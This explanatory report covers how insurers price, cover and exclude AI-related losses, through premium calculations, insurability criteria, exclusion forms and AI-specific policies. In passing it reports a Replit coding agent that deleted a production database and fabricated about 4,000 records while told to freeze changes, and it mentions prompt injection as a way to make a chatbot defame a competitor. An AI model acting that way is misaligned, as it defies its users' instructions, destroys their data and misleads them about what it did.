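# How insurers underwrite and price AI failure, misuse and liability

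## How insurers price a risk and what they need to know about it

Under an insurance contract, the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for specified losses that occur during the policy's term, usually a year. AI insurance covers losses that an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps cause. For example, the system may give a customer false information, delete a database, or generate a cloned voice that a fraudster uses to persuade an employee to transfer money. Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover such losses, others have begun to exclude them, and many older policies do not mention AI.

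An underwriter decides which risks an insurer accepts, on what terms and at what price. In most kinds of insurance the underwriter starts from a long record of past claims. For AI that record barely exists, so underwriters rely on substitutes such as test results, audits, lawsuits and disaster scenarios.

Insurance premiums might serve as an outside estimate of AI risk. Companies that build AI systems assess the risks of their own products and have a stake in the result, whereas an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk and loses customers if it overestimates it. Whether premiums can serve this purpose depends on what goes into them besides the risk.

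### Sources of loss and kinds of cover

An AI system can cause a loss simply by failing. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database and fabricated about 4,000 records while under instructions to freeze all changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) lists both cases among the common failures of AI agents. Its lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and gains if businesses decide they need it.

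A misused AI system may work exactly as its user wants. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 fraud in which criminals cloned a chief financial officer's face and voice for a video conference and obtained $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong.

Legal liability is another source of loss, since a court can make a company pay for harm its system did to someone else. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature that, it alleges, cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Liability overlaps with the other two sources, as the Air Canada case shows, but it can change without any change in the harm done. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its own negligence,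 even though this prevents no accidents. Even serious harm costs a liability insurer nothing if nobody can sue over it.

Insurers also distinguish policies by whose loss they pay for. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss. Third-party cover, or liability insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to other people, and generally the cost of a legal defence. If an AI agent deletes its owner's database, the cost of restoring the data is a first-party loss. If the database belongs to a client who sues, the same mistake leads to a third-party claim.

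Businesses mostly buy these covers in standard types of policy, known as lines, which are older than today's AI systems:

- Commercial general liability insurance covers claims by outsiders for bodily injury, property damage and personal injury arising from the policyholder's operations or products.
- Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches, ransomware and network outages, including the cost of the response.
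- Technology errors and omissions insurance covers liability for mistakes, oversights or negligence in technology products and services.
- Directors and officers insurance covers a company's leaders, and often the company itself, against claims such as mismanagement or misleading disclosure.

Cyber policies usually combine liability and first-party cover. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) found in *Insurability of Cyber Risk* that typical policies cover liability for leaked personal data and also pay the policyholder for lost profit, data restoration and extortion.

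### From expected loss to premium

Unlike most sellers, an insurer has to set a price before it knows what the product will cost, and it learns the cost only after the sale, sometimes many years later. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries (the specialists who estimate insurance costs), therefore treats an insurance rate as an estimate of future costs. Past claims matter only as far as they help predict future ones.

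The estimate begins with exposure, the amount of insured activity. In home insurance, one unit of exposure is one house insured for one year; a general liability insurer may count sales revenue, and an AI insurer might count users or calls to a model. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. In Werner and Modlin's example, two million units of exposure produce 100,000 claims costing $300 million. Frequency is 5% and severity is $3,000, and multiplying them gives an average loss of $150 per unit, which actuaries call the pure premium. Multiplying the pure premium by a policy's exposure gives that policy's expected loss. The insurer in the example charges an average of $200 per unit, so a quarter of its premium income goes to something other than claims.

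Suppose a company wants liability cover for an AI customer-service agent, and the underwriter estimates a 2% chance of a claim during the year and a cost of $400,000 if one occurs. The expected loss is 2% of $400,000, or $8,000. The underwriter then adds a risk loading of $2,000, because the estimate may be wrong and because the actual loss will be either nothing or $400,000. The loading brings the total to $10,000.

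Expenses and profit come next. Sahasrabuddhe, in *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations*, part of an open actuarial textbook, divides by whatever share of the premium remains after expenses and profit, because items such as brokers' commissions and premium taxes are percentages of the final price. If expenses and profit together take 30% of the premium, the calculation is:

Premium = (expected loss + risk loading) ÷ (1 − share for expenses and profit) = ($8,000 + $2,000) ÷ 0.70 = $14,286

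Expenses and profit come to $4,286, and the premium is about 1.8 times the expected loss. An outsider who mistook the premium for the expected loss would conclude that the chance of a claim was nearly 3.6%. An outsider who knew that 30% of the premium goes to expenses and profit could work out only that the other $10,000 covers the expected loss and the risk loading together. Insurers with quite different opinions of the same AI system can therefore charge the same price, because $10,000 fits a 2% chance of a claim with a $2,000 risk loading, a 2.5% chance with no loading, or a 1% chance with a $6,000 loading.

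Trout and colleagues propose a formula like this for AI agents. They multiply severity, probability and exposure, adjust the result for the system's design and sector, add a loading for losses that hit many policyholders at once, and divide by one minus the profit margin. The main difficulty is finding values for these inputs.

The policy's terms also change the insurer's expected loss. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. With a $50,000 deductible, the insurer in the example would pay $350,000 on a claim, and its expected loss would fall to $7,000. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, often in total for the year. With a $250,000 limit and no deductible, the expected loss would be $5,000. Neither change makes the AI system safer, so a premium means little without its deductible and limit. The premium also doesn't reflect losses above the limit.

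### Pooling, capital and reinsurance

Selling just one such policy would be a gamble. The insurer expects to pay $8,000, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely outcomes scatter around the average, is $56,000, seven times as much. An insurer makes the total predictable by selling many policies whose losses are independent, meaning that a claim on one does not make a claim on another more likely. For 100 such policies, the expected total is $800,000 and the standard deviation is $560,000, or 70% of the expected total. For 10,000 policies, the expected total is $80 million and the standard deviation is $5.6 million, or 7%. Expected losses grow in proportion to the number of policies, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root because good and bad luck partly cancel out, an effect known as the law of large numbers.

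Losses no longer average out when claims are not independent. If a single fault in a widely used AI model triggered either all 10,000 claims or none, the expected total would still be $80 million, but the insurer would face a 2% chance of a $4 billion bill.

Pooling leaves some uncertainty even in good conditions, so the insurer holds capital beyond the reserves that pay for expected claims. This capital covers losses in years that turn out worse than expected. Regulators typically require enough capital to survive a loss so severe that it should occur only once in 200 years, according to Trout and colleagues.

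Policyholders pay for the return that investors require on that capital. Sahasrabuddhe gives an example in which an insurer holds $1 of capital for every $2 of premium, its investors require 12% a year after tax, and the tax rate is 30%. The insurer then needs a pre-tax profit equal to 8.6% of premium. Investing the capital at 5% earns 2.5% of premium, so underwriting must supply the other 6.1%. Riskier cover needs more capital. If the insurer had to hold $1 for every $1 of premium, the required underwriting profit would rise to about 12% of premium, even with the same expected loss. Insurers can charge for uncertainty through the profit margin, as here, or through a separate risk loading like the $2,000 above. Some set that loading as a percentage of the expected loss and others in proportion to the standard deviation, a choice that greatly affects the size of the loading for a rare, large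 claim.

An insurer can also pass part of its risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. A reinsurance contract can cover a whole class of policies or a single large one. Reinsurance lets an insurer offer higher limits than its own capital would support. The insurer has to recover the cost of reinsurance through its premiums, so if a few large reinsurers have doubts about AI, prices can rise for policyholders those reinsurers have never examined.

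### Hidden differences and changed behaviour

The calculation so far assumes that the underwriter can tell one policyholder from another. Suppose that half the applicants are careful and have a 1% chance of a $400,000 claim, while the other half are careless and have a 3% chance. If the underwriter can't tell them apart, it charges everyone $14,286. Many of the careful companies will decline, because that is more than three and a half times their expected loss of $4,000. The careless ones have an expected loss of $12,000 and will gladly buy. Once only they remain, the $10,000 that the insurer has left from each premium after expenses and profit does not cover its claims. Insurers call this problem adverse selection. A uniform price attracts the worst risks and drives away the best, and raising it drives away still more of the good ones.

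AI systems are prone to this problem because important differences between them are hard to see from outside. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that give customers financial advice. The two look alike on an application form, but their risks differ enormously if only one has strong output filters and a person to take over difficult calls. Insurers can solve this by inspecting each system and basing its premium on what they find. This also makes the premium more informative, since a price set for the average applicant carries no information about any particular one.

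Moral hazard arises after the sale, because a policyholder who no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it. Insurers respond with deductibles, monitoring, premiums that depend on safety measures, and refusal to pay policyholders who have broken the terms of the policy. The evidence Trout gathers on whether these tools work is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, but Jin and Vasserman found that American drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount already tended to be safer than others, and became 30% safer once monitored. The premium for an AI system therefore depends partly on how the insurer expects its owner to behave once insured.

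With misuse, insurance can also change the behaviour of criminals. A kidnapper may prefer a victim with ransom insurance, and a ransomware gang may prefer a company with cyber cover. Trout calls this third-party moral hazard and concludes that insurers find it harder to reduce losses from deliberate misuse. These losses are also harder to predict because the frequency of attacks depends on what the attackers expect to be paid.

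### Which risks are insurable

In 1982 Berliner listed conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. Biener and colleagues count nine, grouped as actuarial, market and societal, while Leung and colleagues count eight and condense them into six. The table shows those six conditions with Leung and colleagues' verdicts on two AI risks: hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, and the failure of a foundation model, a general AI model on which many companies have built their products.

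| Criterion | What it requires | Hallucination | Failure of a shared foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The loss is accidental | Met | Met |
| Assessability | The insurer can estimate probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
| Independence | Losses do not strike many policyholders together | Met | Not met |
| Bounded maximum loss | The largest possible loss has a manageable ceiling | Met | Not met |
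| Economic feasibility | Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Met | Not met |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | The policyholder does not bring the loss about | Met | Met |

Independence is the criterion that AI most obviously puts in doubt. If thousands of businesses depend on one model, a defect in it can produce claims from all of them at once. Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss unbounded and judge that no buyer would pay a premium large enough to cover that possibility. An insurer's policy limits do cap its losses, but those limits may add up to far more than its capital. Cyber insurers have faced a milder form of the problem. Of the 994 cyber losses that Biener and colleagues drew from a database covering 1971 to 2009, 16.8% were connected with a loss at another firm.

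The full marks for hallucination look generous. Leung and colleagues treat these losses as often independent between deployments, but one of their own examples of a shared failure is a change to a foundation model that makes it hallucinate on a certain kind of question. They consider pricing feasible partly because several insurers quote for the risk, but insurers may be willing to sell cover at the wrong price.

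Assessability is also in doubt because AI insurance has little claims history. Actuaries usually work from three to seven years of claims. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any product that expressly covers AI, and two of the specialist sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been writing such policies for less than two years. More time will not fully solve this. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, so old claims involve systems that few people still use.

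Even a large set of losses can give an unreliable average if a few are enormous. The cyber losses in Biener and colleagues' data averaged $40.5 million, but half were below $1.9 million. An insurer whose records lacked the largest, a $13.3 billion money-laundering case at the Bank of China, would have estimated the average loss to be about a third lower.

Leung and colleagues find that two narrower risks fail the requirement that losses be unintended. One is "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without their employer's approval, and the other is "AI-washing", where a company misrepresents its use of AI to investors. AI-washing is ordinary misrepresentation about a new subject, and liability insurers have never covered deliberate falsehoods.

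### What a premium would have to reflect

Actuaries call a premium built up from costs, like the $14,286 above, a technical price. Insurers often charge a different amount, and Werner and Modlin list regulation, operational constraints and market conditions among the reasons. The difference can be large for a new risk. Trout finds that insurers tend to price novel risks high at first because they are unsure both of the risk and of what their own wording covers. But in a competitive market, some may charge too little to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do. The premium for AI cover may therefore reflect an insurer's uncertainty or its attempt to gain market share.

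A premium is an outside estimate of risk only if it varies with the expected loss from the particular system it covers. The insurer needs evidence about that system and enough of its own money at stake to care whether the evidence is right. Outsiders need to know the deductible, the limit, the exclusions and something about the loading to work back from the price to the risk. The insured losses must also resemble the harm that people want to measure; a liability premium can at best estimate what courts and settlements will cost the insurer. One check is to compare the premiums of two companies of the same size in the same business whose AI systems fail at different rates. If the premiums are the same, the price is an estimate for the industry and gives no information about either system.

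## What policies cover, exclude or leave unsaid about AI

An insurer has silent AI exposure when a policy neither covers AI losses by name nor excludes them, which means it may have to pay for losses its underwriters never considered. Lyons (2026) observes in *Arising Out of AI?* that for most of AI's commercial expansion, traditional policies covered such losses because nothing in their wording excluded them. Silence is a problem for buyers too. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Old policies for new technology* that a business may count on cover that its insurer later disputes, or may assume it has none and never make a valid claim.

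When a general liability policy doesn't mention AI, its premium has to cover whatever AI losses occur, but it includes no specific charge for them. If the insurer bases its premiums on revenue, two shops with the same sales pay the same premium, even if only one of them has a chatbot.

### One false statement under several policies

Suppose a furniture retailer installs a customer-service chatbot bought from a software vendor. A shopper asks about a competing store, and the chatbot falsely replies that the store is under investigation for fraud. The competitor loses customers and sues the retailer for defamation. In a real and much larger case of this kind, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

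The retailer would probably turn first to its general liability policy. Coverage B of the standard American policy pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The law firm Shumaker lists defamation among the ordinary claims companies expect this insurance to cover. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the retailer can argue that it doesn't matter whether an employee or a chatbot made the false statement.

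An internet search company would have less coverage under a general liability policy, because standard forms exclude most Coverage B claims against publishers, broadcasters and search providers. Such companies buy media liability insurance, which covers defamation as a core risk. Leung and colleagues class media policies as silent on AI, but report that some insurers have begun to add exceptions or lower limits for it.

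Errors and omissions insurance covers negligent work for clients. Chubb, a large insurer, tells risk managers that incorrect advice from a model may still be an errors and omissions loss. But the competitor is not the retailer's client and took no advice from it. Technology errors and omissions insurance fits even less well because, as the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re points out, it protects companies that provide technology, not those that deploy it. The chatbot's vendor may have such a policy, which gives the retailer a reason to blame the vendor, but the vendor can reply that the retailer configured the chatbot badly.

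A cyber policy usually requires an attack or a data breach before it pays. Gallagher Re finds that cyber insurance may pay when criminals use AI as a means of attack, but generally not when an AI system's own output defames someone. But if an outsider planted hidden instructions (a technique called prompt injection) that made a retailer's chatbot defame a competitor, the retailer could claim to be the victim of a cyberattack. Leung and colleagues consider it unsettled whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system under cyber policies.

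Other AI losses are just as hard to match to a policy. Chubb treats a chatbot that leaks personal information as an ordinary cyber incident. If an AI failure halts a logistics platform, either cyber or property insurance may pay for the lost business, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The deepfake fraud at Arup could lead to claims under crime and cyber policies, and Rosanes expects insurers and policyholders to argue over whether the employee made the transfer voluntarily.

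### Silent cyber as the precedent

Insurers had the same problem with computer attacks and called it "silent cyber." Standard property and liability policies turned out to cover hacking and data breaches that insurers had not priced. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine through corporate networks around the world and destroyed data. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, but the New Jersey courts ruled for Merck.

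Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of many separate insurers, responded with bulletins that required insurers to explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses in their property business by 2020, according to Leung and colleagues. Insurers moved much of the risk into dedicated cyber policies, where it had its own premium and claims record.

AI is harder than a cyber event to separate from other causes of a loss. Leung and colleagues explain that the question with silent cyber was usually whether a cyber event was part of another loss. The parties to an AI claim may disagree about whether the system caused the loss, was a tool that a person used to cause it, was a defective product, or was only in the background. Insurers are nevertheless following the same course as they did with silent cyber, and faster. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) argues that the exposure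 is growing faster than insurers can adapt their policy wording, questionnaires and claims procedures.

### The exclusion forms

Most American insurers adopt or modify standard liability forms rather than writing their own. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts such forms. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, reports that ISO forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, so a new ISO exclusion can spread quickly.

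ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, with an edition date of January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reproduces Verisk's descriptions of three of them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
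- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products already sold and work already completed.

Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would give the furniture retailer's insurer grounds to refuse the defamation claim. CG 35 08 would not, because the claim involves neither bodily injury nor property damage. Depending on the form, the retailer could therefore lose cover for a faulty AI-designed chair but keep it for the chatbot, or the reverse.

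Some insurers have gone further and filed their own exclusions. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley filed what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. A separate Berkley filing for general liability and other lines bars cover for the use, deployment or development of AI. Leung and colleagues also found that some errors and omissions policies for architects and engineers exclude AI-generated specifications, drawings and code. They list AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia among the other insurers with their own filings.

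### "Arising out of" and the reach of the wording

Much depends on how courts read the phrase "arising out of". American courts have often read it to require only some causal connection, which favours an insurer that relies on an exclusion. But they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If an error in the estimate leads to a collapse, CG 40 47 could remove cover for the whole claim. If defective bolts unrelated to the estimate caused the collapse, the insurer's argument is much weaker. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a broader exclusion, from an actual policy, that extends to claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's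 use of generative AI. Because the builder used generative AI on the job, that wording could let the insurer refuse to pay even if the bolts were at fault, without showing that AI contributed to the collapse.

It is also unclear whose AI the wording applies to. The Haynes Boone example refers to use by the insured, so its application to a subcontractor's software is open to argument. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, describes a webinar by Insuraviews, which analyses insurers' regulatory filings. The presenters found that the definitions in these filings do not distinguish a company's internal AI tools from services it buys from others.

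It is unclear whether policy wording about generative AI applies to AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", with text, images, audio, video and code as examples (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). Today's agents can plainly do this, since they consist of language models connected to other software. If an agent opens the wrong valve, the insurer can argue that the damage arose out of a command the model generated. The policyholder can argue that an action is not content, and that buyers expect a generative AI exclusion to concern false or infringing material.

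Specialists do not use "generative AI" consistently either. Trout and colleagues say all AI agents are generative because of the models inside them, but in the rest of their work they reserve the term for systems that do not reason, plan or act. Some insurers have tried to prevent disputes over whether the term covers agents. Insuraviews found filings whose definitions expressly include autonomous agents.

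The insurer seems to have the better argument about agents, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was doing when the loss occurred. It is less clear whether the definition covers older kinds of AI. Lyons imagines a miscalibrated vision system that approves an entire run of defective products. The system only sorts images, but a "pass" verdict might count as a response. None of these accounts mentions a court ruling on the new forms, so an underwriter who relies on an exclusion is also estimating how judges will read it.

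### How far the exclusions have spread

The best count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage searched state filings through 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were already in force. The records covered the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. New filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

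The number of records can overstate how widely insurers use these forms. One insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records, and an approved form may never appear in a customer's contract. The Big "I" calls such filings a "back-pocket tool", because insurers often obtain approval in advance and then apply a form only to customers they consider risky. The count could also understate use of the forms, because it covers admitted insurers, which hold a state licence and must file their forms, but omits most of the surplus lines market, where insurers can write unusual risks with fewer restrictions.

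According to the webinar, seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026, and two of them, Liberty Mutual and AXA, for almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions concerned umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss has exhausted the limit of an underlying policy. Regulators had approved over 41% of all the exclusions filed and rejected less than 1%, for reasons that included overly broad language and missing definitions.

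By November 2026 some in the industry thought that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. Erin Kenneally says so in an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so it benefits if they think they lack that evidence. The filings show that insurers had permission to exclude generative AI almost everywhere in the United States, but not how many businesses had lost cover.

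### Policies that cover AI by name

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against AI losses. Many of the sellers are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. The table, based mainly on Leung and colleagues' catalogue, describes six of the main products.

| Product | What it covers | Intended buyer | Start |
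|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI Liability | Model errors and agent failures, including hallucination | Companies whose technology policies underinsure their own AI | April 2025 |
| AIUC AI Liability | Agents' hallucinations, data leaks and infringement of intellectual property | Companies whose agents undergo an audit against the AIUC-1 standard | July 2025 |
| Testudo AI Liability | Liability from generative AI systems | Mid-sized companies that deploy vendors' AI | January 2026 |
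| HSB AI Liability | Liability from AI | Small and medium-sized businesses | March 2026 |
| Coalition Deepfake Response | Costs of responding to a deepfake | Coalition's cyber customers | December 2025 |
| Google Cloud Risk Protection Program, AI endorsement | AI workloads, without a public list of covered failures | Google Cloud customers | May 2025 |

Leung and colleagues give limits for only two of the six. AIUC advertises $50 million, and Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Either limit is less than half of the $110 million that Wolf River wants from Google. Armilla's capacity comes from several larger companies, including Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*).

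Each product leaves gaps. Coalition's deepfake endorsement pays for the response to a fake video, but cover for the stolen money still depends on the wording of the victim's crime policy. Testudo would suit the furniture retailer, which bought its chatbot from a vendor, but not the vendor. According to the Big "I", Testudo declines companies that sell AI products or customise foundation models, on the grounds that technology errors and omissions policies already cover developers and vendors.

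Testudo's founders told S&P Global that they can produce a quote within an hour from "high-level factors" about the customer's base model provider, business application and wider business. Prices based on these factors can vary by type of business, but two furniture shops whose chatbots use the same model would probably get similar quotes, even if one had much better safeguards.

Other insurers have added AI to existing policies. AXA XL introduced a generative AI endorsement for cyber insurance in October 2024, and Coalition put AI wording in its basic cyber policy in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* describes the insurer CFC's more recent decision to add explicit AI language to seven of its main lines. Apollo, a Lloyd's insurer that covers autonomous systems, announced a programme in March 2026 with the broker Marsh for Uber's autonomous vehicles. Munich Re's aiSure, which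 backs vendors' performance guarantees, dates from 2018.

Affirmative AI cover can overlap with older policies. Several sellers describe an attack on an AI system as a model failure, while a cyber insurer would call it unauthorised access. Leung and colleagues suggest that prompt injection claims might therefore move from cyber policies to AI policies. They think it more likely that cyber insurance will remain the main source of payment and that AI policies will cover what cyber policies do not. Cyber insurance has come to cover new kinds of attack before.

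### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues built a grid of 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products to see which losses are covered. The threats range from hallucination and deepfake fraud to the failure of a shared foundation model. Of the products, 14 are affirmative, six are traditional lines and six are sets of exclusions. Three people independently assigned each of the 1,430 cells to one of four categories. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, settled disagreements by discussion, and chose the more cautious category where doubt remained.

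| Category | Cells | Share of all cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The affirmative share of 52.7% is an upper bound. The coders rarely had access to the contracts, so they counted a threat such as hallucination as covered if an insurer's public material named it. Marketing material seldom lists the conditions and exceptions that determine the outcome of a claim. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this method is awkward for a study of silent exposure, which exists because contracts can differ from what people believe about them. They expect a recount based on actual policy wording to find substantially fewer affirmative cells.

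Products marketed in broad language also receive more affirmative cells than those that make narrow promises. AIUC's policy has 44 and Coalition's AI cyber endorsement has 41, together 35% of all affirmative cells. Munich Re's aiSure has only 12, although Leung and colleagues describe its scope as more precise. Google Cloud's programme has none because its public material names no individual threats.

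The excluded share is probably an underestimate. Leung and colleagues coded Verisk's forms as excluding only the three threats that the public wording directly captured, but coded one of Berkley's exclusions as applying to 39. They warn that under a broad reading of "arising out of", Verisk's forms would exclude many more threats. If those forms also excluded 39, and the additional cells are currently coded as having no position, the excluded share would rise to about 26% and the affirmative share would fall to about 49%.

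These percentages don't measure how much AI risk insurers carry, because the grid gives one column to a new policy with a handful of customers and one to standard cyber insurance, which many large insurers sell. The grid is more useful for comparing threats. Eight products publicly offer cover for hallucination, but none offers it for employees' unapproved use of AI tools, and none protects insurers against a foundation model failure that affects many policyholders at once.

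### Two figures about hidden exposure

Trout and colleagues report that nearly 50% of Lloyd's underwriters consider their policyholders' AI risk management adequate. They compare this with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, and infer that underwriters underestimate the risk.

The Lloyd's figure comes from an opinion survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in that market. The association ran the survey in mid-2025 because it had no underwriting or claims data on AI, and published the findings in January 2026. Cueto's *Underwriters weigh AI loss scenarios in new study* reports that the survey had 144 respondents, 94% of them underwriters. Even if the respondents were a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

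The survey is decent evidence of what some underwriters believed in 2025, but it only weakly supports the claim that they were wrong. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and AI risk management is a broader subject than agent governance. The two surveys also covered different businesses. Trout and colleagues concede that underwriters may have chosen better-run clients, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

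The other figure is less reliable. Trout and colleagues write that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Rosanes presents this as a finding of their study, but Trout and colleagues took it from a 2026 fact sheet by Aon, an insurance broker that employs three of Trout's co-authors. Their bibliography gives 31 December 2025 as the date they consulted the fact sheet, before March 2026.

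Trout and colleagues do not explain how anyone measured the 90%. A proper calculation would need the expected loss from AI agents under every relevant policy, and in the same passage they quote an industry article saying that portfolio managers have no such data. The figure also predates many of the exclusions now in force, each of which removed some silent exposure. It is reasonable to believe that most exposure was silent in early 2026, given how new and small the affirmative products were, but the 90% figure is best treated as a broker's judgement. Adding up an insurer's silent exposure is a separate task that requires knowing which policyholders use which models.

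### The argument over exclusions

Trout and colleagues defend exclusions as a healthy correction. They think ambiguous wording helps nobody, and that an insurer that pays for risks it never priced may eventually have to abandon a whole line of business. They also argue that agents differ from the risks the old policies were designed for. An employee may fall for a fraudulent email, but a developer can change thousands of agents at once by updating the model behind them, which no employer can do with its staff. Lyons likewise calls the exclusions a rational response to real uncertainty. AIUC, which sells replacement cover, would profit from the exclusions.

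Critics of exclusions argue that they remove cover before a replacement exists. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. By contrast, Trades Coverage found no separate AI policy from an admitted insurer that would restore what contractors lose. According to Rosanes, large construction companies employ risk managers who notice such changes, but smaller ones depend on their brokers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is in effect prohibited. On this view, insurers already regulate AI, but they do it by withdrawing when they could be setting standards for cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports the objection of John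 Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh is a broker and earns its income by finding cover for clients.

The harm that exclusions do depends partly on whether businesses would pay for AI cover. The Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. The main result is the title of its press release, *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover* (2025). Trout and colleagues report that over two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums. For a company that spends $50,000 a year on insurance, 10% is $5,000, about a third of the $14,286 premium calculated earlier for a customer-service agent. Demand has been weaker than the survey suggests, which Risk & Insurance attributes to the absence of large-scale losses so far.

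Exclusions are weak evidence of how dangerous insurers think AI is. An insurer might exclude AI because it expects large losses, because it cannot estimate them, or because keeping an approved exclusion form available for later use costs almost nothing. Leung and colleagues note that many of the excluded threats are insurable, since other companies in their grid offer to cover them.

Insuraviews' presenters expect insurers to use both blanket exclusions and exclusions with exceptions for AI use that the policyholder discloses and an outsider can audit. An insurer can apply a blanket exclusion without knowing anything about the policyholder's system, but to grant an exception, an underwriter would have to decide what evidence about the system is good enough.

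## Performance guarantees priced from measured error rates

Underwriters get their most direct evidence about an AI system by counting its errors across thousands of similar decisions, once the correct answers are known. Insurers use these counts to price performance guarantees, in which an AI vendor promises to pay the customer if its system fails to meet a stated measure. The vendor pays the insurer a premium, and the insurer reimburses what the vendor owes under the guarantee. The customer does not have to prove negligence, so the underwriter does not have to predict how a court would rule.

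The reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that the product, aiSure, attracted few buyers at first but had enough business by 2021 for a dedicated team. aiSure now also covers companies' own losses from the AI they use and some lawsuits. In February 2026, the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling a version with limits of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and markets the policies, while Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analytics, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). Most public information about this cover comes from these two companies, which profit from selling it.

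### How a guarantee becomes a policy

The vendor and the insurer first agree on what the model does and where it works. Michael Berger, who led Munich Re's AI team, explained in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications* that the guarantee does not apply if a customer uses the model outside that scope.

They also choose a measure and a threshold. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave three examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*: a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Peter Bärnreuther, a Munich Re underwriter whom Deighan and Diesinger (2025) interviewed for *Insuring Non-Determinism*, described a solar software company that guarantees to detect every fault in its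 customers' panels with no false alarms.

The insurer then examines the test data and how the vendor produced it. *Insuring AI*, Prosiegel's slides for a 2023 Casualty Actuarial Society seminar, divides Munich Re's review into two parts. The first covers the vendor's process, including how it prepares data, trains the model, and monitors and updates it. The second covers how the model performs in stress tests and how its performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Variation between subsets matters because a model with a 2% error rate overall may have a 10% error rate for one customer.

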